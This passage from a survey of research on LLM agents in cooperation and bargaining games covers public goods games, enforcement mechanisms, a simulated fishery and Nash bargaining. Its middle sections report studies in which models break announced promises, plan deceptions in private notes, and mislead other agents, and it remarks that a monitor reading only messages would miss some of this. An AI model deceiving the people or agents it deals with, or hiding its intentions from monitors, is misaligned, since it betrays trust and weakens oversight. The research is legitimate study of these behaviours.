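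Earlier researchers had found that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less than ordinary models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran 100 single-round trials of a public goods game with each model. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of them and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in all 100 and its reasoning version in 2. GPT-4o itself cooperated in only a third of trials when the researchers made it work through 15 reasoning steps first.

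Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. But not all reasoning models free-rode. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its low and medium reasoning settings, gave about half its tokens and seldom less than a quarter.

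In the baseline of Tewolde and colleagues, however, Gemini without reasoning and the non-reasoning Qwen model also defect. They suspect that developers train all recent models on text produced by reasoning models. Their prompts may also have contributed. They told every model to maximise its own points, an instruction that was enough to make several models defect in Pal and colleagues' experiments, whereas Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal. Tewolde and colleagues also asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to think step by step, so that Gemini is their only test of play without written reasoning. The divide between reasoning and non-reasoning models already had an exception in Li and Shirado's trials, where DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Switching off reasoning clearly does not guarantee cooperation, but the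 evidence that newer models are more selfish by disposition is weaker.

Li and Shirado also showed that such play lowers a group's earnings. Groups of four played ten rounds, and those made up of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while those made up of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on. A user would gain by choosing o1 over GPT-4o in such a group, but if all users did so, they would all earn less.

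### How each mechanism changes the game

All four mechanisms let players keep their original moves and add no points from outside the game. Each works by changing what a defector can expect.

Repetition relies on *direct reciprocity*, in which one player helps another who can return the favour. In this prisoner's dilemma the grim-trigger threshold is again 1/2, well below the continuation probability of 0.8.

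Reputation relies on *indirect reciprocity*. Players change partners every round, but each sees how the new partner behaved in the last three rounds. A player who defects may never meet the same partner again, but the next partners will see the defection.

A simple record of this kind is ambiguous, because a player who defected last round may have been punishing a known defector or exploiting a cooperator. A rule called *standing* separates the two cases. Everyone starts as good and becomes bad only by defecting against someone good, and players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To apply the rule, a player must also know about the partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested both a simple record and a fuller one, which added the histories of past partners, of those partners' partners, and so on.

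In mediation, each model first proposes a mediator, a published rule that sets the move it will make for players who delegate to it, depending on how many do. The models then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the program installs the one with the most votes. Finally, each model either delegates or makes its own move. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator that cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does.

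| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than defecting. It earns the same if Column makes its own move, and 2 points instead of 1 if Column delegates. But if the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could defect and collect 3 points, and the original dilemma would return.

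Contracts go through the same proposal and voting stages. A contract attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Column does, so cooperation strictly dominates. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because a player gains 1 point by defecting in the original game. If both cooperate, neither pays.

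### What the models did with them

Tewolde and colleagues paired every model with every other and rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. In the single-game columns below, each game's payoffs are rescaled in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
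| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues extend the reasoning of the folk theorem to show that each mechanism can, in theory, support full cooperation among selfish players. With the simple record, or with any record cut off after a few rounds, they prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, not that it is subgame perfect. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the mechanisms differ in how much they help players reach the cooperative equilibrium instead.

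Once everyone has signed the contract in the example, players need almost no shared expectations, because cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Delegating to a good mediator is nearly as easy to justify. Under repetition, a player has to believe that its partner will reward cooperation later. Under reputation, it has to believe that strangers will do so, and those strangers must also read the record in the same way. The average scores follow this order.

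This ranking does not hold in every game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and the contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In that game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did. The models were worse at designing mediators for it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. In a group of three, a single player who doesn't delegate can undo the arrangement.

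The theoretical thresholds for δ also fail to predict where repetition works. Under grim trigger, a δ of 1/4 is enough to sustain the highest price in the traveler's dilemma, while the partner in the trust game needs a δ of 5/8 to keep sharing. Yet the models scored 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, even though they were told that the game would probably continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. Cooperation seems to depend more on the kind of game than on how δ compares with the threshold that makes cooperation rational.

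An average payoff can also hide an unequal division. Payments under a contract move points between players without changing the average, so some players can end up with more than they would get if everyone cooperated, and others with less than they would get if everyone defected. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, below the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, above the 1.5 that everyone gets when all contribute. These figures varied a great deal between the three repetitions of each match-up, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

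Repetition can also be combined with rivalry between teams. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six copies of a small model into two teams and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two of the three models they tested cooperated more when they met both team-mates and rivals than under either repetition or team rivalry alone, even in the first round against an unidentified opponent. However, the goal in the prompt also changed, from the highest personal score to the highest personal and group score. Two team-mates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate and 5 if one exploits the other, so the new goal could explain part of the increase.

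### What happens when successful models spread

The scores in the table assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, users would tend to switch to whichever model earns most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average. Let xᵢ be the share of model i and fᵢ its payoff against the current population. With the exponential form and the rate of 0.1 that they used, the share at the next step is

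xᵢ′ = xᵢ e^(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(0.1 fⱼ).

The sum in the denominator keeps the shares adding up to 1. Small differences in points matter because they accumulate. If one model steadily earns 0.05 points more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 148 over the simulation's 1,000 steps.

With no mechanism, selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 as defectors displaced the more cooperative GPT-4o. Selection raised the average when there was a mechanism, to 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under mediation and contracts.

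This happens because, as in Axelrod's simulation of a changing field, exploiters do badly once their victims become rare, while models that cooperate conditionally keep earning the full payoff with each other. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common and the second-lowest at the end.

This is good evidence that the mechanisms reward cooperation among these six models, but weaker evidence about a world in which developers compete, because no model in the simulation changes its behaviour and no new one enters. A final score of 1 requires only that some of the six cooperate fully with each other and that none of the rest does better against them. A model trained to exploit these survivors might succeed where GPT-4o failed, but Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future work.

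### Reputation and the donor game

Reputation is missing from these results because the simulation needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and under reputation a player's payoff depends on everyone its partners have met. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* comes closer to showing how selection works under reputation. It uses the *donor game*, in which twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them, and one agent in each pair may give up some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity, but the donor sees how the recipient has behaved before.

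After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game repeats for ten generations. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did best. They developed increasingly elaborate rules against free-riders, some of which took account of how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o groups became less trusting over the generations. The option to pay to punish others improved the Claude groups' results further but did not help the GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash groups. Results could differ between runs of the same model.

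The theory of this game explains why elaborate rules might be necessary. In the simplest scheme, giving raises a donor's *image score*, refusing lowers it, and agents give only to those with a high enough score. If the donor gives up c and the recipient gains b, the scheme keeps free-riders out when qb > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 2c, donors must know the score more than half the time.

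The scheme is vulnerable, however, to agents who give to everyone. When there are no free-riders, these agents do just as well as those who check scores, so they can become common, and a population that gives to everyone is easy to exploit. Game theorists call such agents *second-order free-riders* because they leave punishment to others. Every rule that withstands them treats refusing to help a bad recipient as justified, as the standing rule does.

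Extra information should therefore help, and it apparently did for the Claude groups in the donor game. In CoopEval, however, models cooperated less when they had the fuller record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, or that, like people, they do better with simple rules. Another reason may be that the donor-game agents were copies of one model and read each other's strategies, so they could converge on a common standard. The six models in CoopEval had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour.

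The average scores make the finding look more secure than it is. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did worse in three of the five tested combinations of δ and record length, and better in the other two.

It is much clearer that both kinds of record performed poorly. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They did punish partners who had just defected, by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. A player therefore gained little from a good record, and indirect reciprocity cannot work without that reward.

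### A shared fishery

In many real dilemmas, people draw on a common resource instead of contributing to a pool. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates such dilemmas in an environment called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

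If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x, then 2(h − x) tons remain after doubling. The stock does not shrink if 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month from a full lake, or 120 tons each over a year. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get nothing more.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 simulations per model across the fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Eight of the 13 models in their main comparison never lasted the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, lasted in 53% of runs. The stronger models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other. Adding a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%.

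These failures may reflect poor planning rather than selfishness. Emptying the lake in the first month is a bad plan even for a greedy agent if the others are at all likely to hold back, and the models that lasted longest were also the best at working out a sustainable catch in separate tests. Piatti and colleagues found that models survived four months longer on average when reminded that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They describe this as moral reasoning of the form "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also gave the sustainable limit as a number, so the models had less arithmetic to do.

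Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model and found that the same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. Among the newer models they added, GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month but lasted the full year with the reminder. DeepSeek-V3 lasted the year without it and earned 119.4 of the possible 120 tons. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a one-round test can be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it can talk and its choices affect later rounds.

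The success of mixed groups depended on their composition. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one GPT-4o mini kept the lake going. The GPT-4o mini fished too much at first but cut back after the others objected. With two copies of GPT-4o mini, the group lasted in one run out of three, and with three or four it never did. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can improve weak ones, but a group of four copies of GPT-4-turbo and one GPT-4o mini failed to keep the lake going.

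The story used to present the game also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics the same, eight of 11 models lasted the year, including several that had emptied the lake within two months. The agents sometimes proposed a rota for taking out the rubbish, but never proposed one for fishing.

### Who would enforce the rules

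In CoopEval, the program that runs the game also keeps the records, makes the mediator's moves and collects the payments, without cost or error. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to do this work. Repetition requires the least of this work, since the players only have to recognise each other and remember earlier rounds. Reputation requires stable identities and a reliable record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a version in which agents spread reputations themselves through public gossip, but agents do not always have a reason to gossip truthfully.

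A mediator must be a third party that the players trust to follow its published rule and that controls the moves they delegate. A navigation service that routes all its users' cars could be one. A contract needs an authority that can verify what each player did and make defectors pay, such as a court or a trading platform that holds deposits. The players also need a means of payment that they both value. The comparison between 0.80 for contracts and 0.59 for repetition does not account for these requirements, so repetition may still be the better choice where no such authority exists.

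Players can also enforce cooperation themselves, at their own expense. In the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could join a group whose members could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits from enforcement but each member would rather someone else spent the tokens. People in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Its groups still contributed well, but they contained no free-riders, so the results do not show whether rewards alone would have kept contributions high if there had been one.

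*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a follow-up to GovSim, lets five agents propose and vote on rules for their fishery, and the program then carries them out. The rules can fine agents who catch too much, move resources between agents or expel someone from the group. When fish were plentiful, making their own rules raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five agents, a shortage that no catch limit could fix.

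## Promises made and broken in repeated group games

The contracts in CoopEval worked because the program collected the payments. Often, though, agents can only tell each other what they will do, and nobody enforces it. Sellers who agree on a price are in this position, and so are rival states that signal restraint in a crisis. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such promises in *When Agents Lie*, using groups of five agents. Each agent announced an action before each round and could then *break its commitment* by taking a different one. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

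### Plan, announcement, action

Each round has four steps.

1. **Private plan.** Each agent writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. **Announcement.** The agents speak in a fixed order. Each sees its own plan and all earlier announcements.
3. **Action.** Each agent reads all the announcements, sees its own plan again and privately chooses an action.
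4. **Trust score.** The program reveals every action and payoff. Each agent then writes a short assessment of every other agent, with a score from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). The program adds these notes to the agent's next planning prompt.

Comparing the three choices gives four categories.

| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Category |
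| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| No | Yes | Planned to lie, but kept to the announcement |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

Let p be the planned action, m the announced one and a the final one, and let # count the cases across all agents and rounds. The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the plan:

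premeditation rate = #(a ≠ m and m ≠ p) / #(a ≠ m).

For example, in one game, 1.3% of GPT-5.2's choices were premeditated deceptions and 27.9% were impulsive deviations, so its premeditation rate was 4.5% (1.3/29.2).

The agents played six games:

- *Diner's Dilemma*: five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2.
- *Public goods*: each agent has 5 tokens. The program multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
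- *Tragedy of the commons*: each agent catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- *Volunteer's dilemma*: a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers.
- *El Farol bar*: going to the bar brings 10 points if at most two agents go and costs 5 if more do. Staying home brings 0.
- *Weakest link*: each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.

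Three models and six games gave 18 conditions in which all agents in a group used the same model. Another 108 conditions mixed two models, with one or two agents in the minority. Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds.

### When an announcement deserves belief

In the Diner's Dilemma, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and 6 points to the bill. The diner pays only 1.2 of those 6 points, and so gains 3.8 points whatever the others order. As in a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to order the cheap dish therefore doesn't change anyone's best choice. The public goods game has the same structure, since a player who contributes a token gets only 0.3 tokens back from it.

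Announcements can matter more in the other games, where an agent's best action depends on what the others do. Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intent *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listeners believed it, and *self-signaling* if the speaker would want them to believe it only when it is true. In the weakest-link game, listeners have good reason to believe a promise of full effort. The promise is self-committing because full effort is the best reply to full effort. An agent that secretly plans low effort also gains nothing by promising more, since everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort.

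The volunteer's dilemma is harder. All five agents want somebody to volunteer, but each wants it to be someone else. If one agent promises to volunteer and the rest believe it and decline, that agent should keep its word. But if all five promise, each can decline and expect another to volunteer.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much talk can convey when interests overlap only partly. Their model concerns facts that the speaker knows, not plans. In its simplest version, the speaker knows a random number x between 0 and 1, and the listener chooses a number y. The listener wants y to equal x, while the speaker wants it to equal x + b, and both lose the square of the distance from their ideal. The listener can't believe an exact report, because the speaker would exaggerate. A report that x lies above or below some cut c can still be credible. The listener responds to the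 two reports with the midpoints c/2 and (1 + c)/2. At the cut, the speaker must be indifferent between these, so its ideal c + b must lie halfway between them:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, and so c = 1/2 − 2b.

If b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and no finer report is credible. Once b reaches 1/4, talk conveys nothing.

Repetition could in principle make even a promise to order the cheap meal worth keeping. Under grim trigger, sustaining cheap orders in the Diner's Dilemma requires δ ≥ (6.8 − 3)/(6.8 − 2), or about 0.79. However, the prompts give neither the number of rounds nor the probability of another round, so the agents could not tell whether δ met this threshold.

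### Promise-keeping depends on the game

The table shows the share of announcements that uniform groups broke, with their mean payoff per round in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (2.00) | 27% (2.00) | 98% (2.99) |
| Public goods | 26% (5.15) | 20% (5.59) | 88% (5.38) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (1.12) | 54% (1.15) | 10% (2.05) |
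| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (−0.73) | 62% (−1.39) | 66% (−0.38) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (−0.88) | 37% (0.71) | 99% (0.01) |
| Weakest link | 15% (0.62) | 0% (5.00) | 25% (2.44) |

How often each model breaks its promises depends on the game. The rate ranges from 15% to 97% for GPT, from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. The weakest-link game, where agents have the least reason to lie in theory, has the lowest rate for GPT and Claude and the second lowest for Llama. In that game, Claude's agents always announced and delivered full effort. GPT's agents mostly kept their word too but earned only 0.62, which suggests that they announced low effort and delivered it.

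Frequent promise-breaking does not necessarily benefit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama both broke nearly every announcement. GPT's agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 10 − 40/5 = 2 points. Llama's agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, so each earned 5 − 10/5 = 3 points. The group's mean payoff is 3 − f, where f is the share of expensive orders, so Llama's mean payoff of 2.99 means that about one order in a hundred was expensive.

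Llama's agents thus count as premeditated deceivers for actions in which they gave up 3.8 points a round to benefit the group. They also gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, near the bottom of the scale. The trust scores evidently depended on whether the other agents kept their word rather than on whether they did harm.

### What changed over ten rounds

Across 20 trials of the volunteer's dilemma, 98% of Llama's agents promised to volunteer in the first round but none did, so everyone lost 5 points. Llama's groups did better afterwards, mostly averaging between 0 and 0.3 points, though a single volunteer would have brought the average to 0.8. GPT, by contrast, broke more promises as the game went on, from 10% in the first round to more than 30% from the fourth round onward.

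Elsewhere, promises often became more reliable. In the public goods game, GPT's agents went from breaking 97% of their announcements to breaking 5%, and Claude's from 100% to 8%. Contributions can be inferred from payoffs, because a group's mean payoff in this game is 5 + c/2, where c is the average contribution. Claude's mean payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents ended up contributing about two tokens each. GPT's ended at 5.03, so its agents were contributing almost nothing and usually saying so in advance.

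Shi and colleagues suggest that agents may turn honest after seeing that deception brings poor results. This could explain Claude's play in the public goods game, but not in the Diner's Dilemma. In that game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but it ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points in both rounds, so honesty did not improve its score.

### Mixed groups

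The largest losses came when one Llama agent joined four agents of another model in the Diner's Dilemma. The table lists the lone agent's mean payoff first, then the majority's.

| Lone agent | Majority | Lone agent announces first | Lone agent announces last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | GPT | 0.82, 2.37 | 0.23, 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02, 2.62 | −0.10, 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15, 2.60 | 6.31, 1.82 |
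| Claude | Llama | 5.99, 1.95 | 5.54, 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.01, 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its treating announcements as commitments. In their account, Llama orders cheap when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order expensive. Announcing last then makes Llama's losses worse because it receives four misleading promises before making its own announcement and treats them all as commitments.

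The data support only part of this. Diners in the same round pay the same share of the bill, so an expensive meal always earns 5 points more than a cheap one. A gap of 2.60 points therefore means that Llama ordered the cheap meal 52 percentage points more often than the Claude agents, who almost never did. But the Claude agents went against only 14% of their announcements in that condition. They usually announced that they would order the expensive meal, and Llama often ordered the cheap one anyway.

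Llama's announcements point to a simpler explanation. The Claude agents always ordered the expensive option, and their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, so Llama must have announced the expensive option in about 80% of rounds. Its rate of broken announcements then implies that it announced the expensive option but ordered the cheap one in roughly four rounds out of ten. It did the same in all-Llama groups, where the habit was harmless because every agent shared it.

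Misplaced trust is more plausible among the GPT agents, who broke 79% of their announcements when Llama spoke first and 88% when it spoke last. But Llama gave them trust scores of only about 1.2 in the early rounds. Speaking last also gave Llama no extra information when it placed its order, because every agent reads all the announcements before acting. Speaking order can matter only through what an agent hears before making its own announcement, and it hardly mattered with a Claude majority.

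The result also depends on having only one Llama agent, at least when the others are GPT agents. In the published tables, two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 points each, against 1.53 for GPT. Either the GPT agents ordered the cheap option about nine times out of ten, or the two models' scores are swapped in the table. They may be swapped, because the rates of broken promises for two GPT agents among three Llama agents in the El Farol game also look reversed.

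Claude and GPT never exploited each other, because both always ordered expensive. When a lone GPT agent joined four Claude agents, the agents began by announcing cheap but soon announced expensive truthfully. Once everyone expects expensive orders, a false promise of a cheap one deceives nobody, and an agent loses nothing by telling the truth. Payoffs stayed at 2 points while trust scores rose, so the higher scores reflected accurate announcements, not cooperation. Shi and colleagues describe this change as complete by the fourth round for both pairings. That description doesn't fit the pairing of a lone Claude agent with GPT agents, in which Claude broke 44% of its announcements over the whole game and the GPT agents broke 66%.

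The largest payoff gap in any game did not harm the agents that earned less. In the El Farol game, a Claude agent that announced last among four Llama agents earned 8.55 points, 8.51 more than they did. The Llama agents were staying at home and would have earned nothing in any case.

### Were the broken promises premeditated?

Across uniform groups, about 79% of broken announcements count as premeditated. The rate is above 90% for every model in the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, but it is 32% for GPT in the El Farol game and 4.5% in the volunteer's dilemma. In those two games, an agent can have a good reason to change its mind after speaking. In the El Farol game, for example, if an agent announces that it will go to the bar and three others then say the same, it is sensible for it to stay at home.

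"Premeditated" suggests that the agent formed an intention and then acted on it, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which encourages it to consider making the two differ. The final prompt asks for its "ACTUAL action" and says that the choice is private. The program also shows the agent its plan again before it announces and before it acts, so the plan may have helped to produce the action rather than just recording a decision already made. Comparing these groups with ones that skip the planning step would help to separate these possibilities, but all 126 conditions include that step.

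A written plan also might not reveal the computation behind a move. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure self-reported. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their deceptive players, whose private reasoning gave no sign of which promises they would keep.

The formula also has a smaller problem. If an agent plans to catch two fish, announces three and catches four, the formula counts the case as premeditated. Shi and colleagues write that such a case is not premeditated, because the agent did not act as planned. This can only affect the three games with more than two actions.

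In their plans, many of these agents had written down a different action from the one they then promised, so they were not making a sincere promise and later giving in to temptation. The plans may, however, be partly a product of the prompt.

### The companion study of single rounds

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about awareness. They tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games. The researchers assigned each model an announcement, described in the prompt as what it had "publicly announced", along with a summary of what the others had said, and tested every possible combination. The models broke 56.6% of these promises. Another model, GPT-5.1, then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning behind the majority of their broken promises showed little or no awareness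 of breaking one.

The two studies asked models for different text. The single-round prompt had no planning step and requested only "brief reasoning", so a model could easily leave out the announcement. What the prompt asks the model to write seems to heavily affect whether broken promises look planned or thoughtless.

The figure of 56.6% is also weak evidence of dishonesty. An agent that ignored its assigned announcement and always made the most profitable choice would match the announcement by chance half the time in games with two actions and a sixth of the time in games with six. Over three games of each kind, it would break two-thirds of its promises on average, which is the rate found for GPT-5 mini (66.7%). Such a model may disregard a promise it did not choose to make, especially as the prompt told it to maximise its payout.

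When the models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 73% of the time if it would not harm the others, but only 38% of the time if it would. In the public goods game, however, where every profitable breach harms the group, four of the nine models broke their promises about as often as the purely self-interested agent would.

The pattern changes again when there are no announcements. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) placed agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could send messages freely. Agents with aligned goals made false reports that their plans had not mentioned, while competing agents planned to withhold information and then sent nothing. A monitor that reads only messages would miss the competing agents' deception.

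### One liar in a group

Later experiments have instructed some agents to lie instead of waiting for models to do so on their own. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this in a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters share the apples, cleaners earn nothing that round, and two cleaners are enough to keep waste from building up. The researchers told one agent to mislead the others for its own benefit, and told the other three not to deceive or take advantage of anyone. When the agents could not send messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 points a round and the others 2.14. When they could, it earned 7.13 and the others 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent told the others it was cleaning.

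Messages had the opposite effect in the same researchers' two-player prisoner's dilemma. After both players had defected, messages raised neutral players' chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. In a simulated population where successful types spread, deceptive players died out. In the cleaning game, as in other public goods games, nobody can punish a liar without harming the whole group.

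Agents that recognise a liar do not always stop cooperating. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used a four-player *stag hunt*, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a single defector spoils the result. They planted agents that signalled cooperation and then defected. The other agents noticed the betrayal within one round, but a substantial fraction kept cooperating even though cooperation could no longer succeed.

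## Bargaining over a price or a contract

In the games described so far, the rules fix the payoffs for every combination of moves. In a negotiation, the players decide the payoffs themselves by agreeing on a price or a contract, which then binds them. Each side has to reach a deal and secure a good share of its value.

### What there is to agree on

A negotiator's *reservation value* is the worst price it would accept. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale in which the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay at most $235,000. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price between these limits leaves both better off, a range negotiation researchers call the *zone of possible agreement*. Its width, $10,000, is the *surplus* that a deal creates. At a price of $232,000, the seller gets $7,000 of the surplus and the buyer gets $3,000. If the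 buyer's limit were below the seller's, there would be no zone of possible agreement, and the right outcome would be no deal.

When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the bargaining is *distributive*. With several issues it can be *integrative*, meaning that both sides can gain by trading concessions. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must settle a move-in date and the length of a lease. The tenant's preferred date is worth 6 points to it, and its preferred length is worth 2. For the landlord, the values are reversed. Each gets 4 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 6 if the tenant chooses the date and the landlord chooses the length.

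To find such trades, negotiators have to reveal their priorities. Both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the one who discloses risks exploitation, so both tend to hold back. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a remedy on people who negotiated the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both people confidentially and proposed a revised contract, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms the pair had overlooked. Unlike this neutral interviewer, an agent that bargains for one side faces the same dilemma about disclosure as a person does.

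### Two theories of how to split the surplus

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for how two rational parties would divide the gains. Let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs without a deal and u₁ and u₂ their payoffs with one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no other deal that both would prefer, treats identical parties identically, and gives the same result whatever units each party uses for its payoffs. Removing options the parties would not have chosen also leaves the result unchanged.

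In the house sale, with prices in thousands of dollars, the rule maximises (p − 225)(235 − p), which gives p = 230. The median price among human pairs in the data that Shah and colleagues used was also $230,000. If the seller had another offer of $229,000, 229 would replace 225 in the formula and the price would rise to $232,000. Each extra dollar in the seller's outside offer raises the price by 50 cents, so negotiators have a reason to invent such offers.

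Nash's rule does not describe how the parties reach the deal. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum worth 1, and each rejection shrinks the sum to δ times its previous value. Here δ measures the players' patience rather than the chance of another round, but the calculation is the same if talks may break down after each rejection.

Let x be the share that a proposer can get. A responder who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The current proposer must therefore offer δx and can keep the rest:

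x = 1 − δx, and so x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the responder 47%. They agree in the first round, because waiting only shrinks the sum. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches the equal division that Nash's rule gives. If the players differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's patience and δ₂ is the responder's. A proposer with δ₁ = 0.4 who faces a responder with δ₂ = 0.9 gets only 16%.

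Unlike the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, so researchers can compare models' behavior with an exact theoretical prediction.

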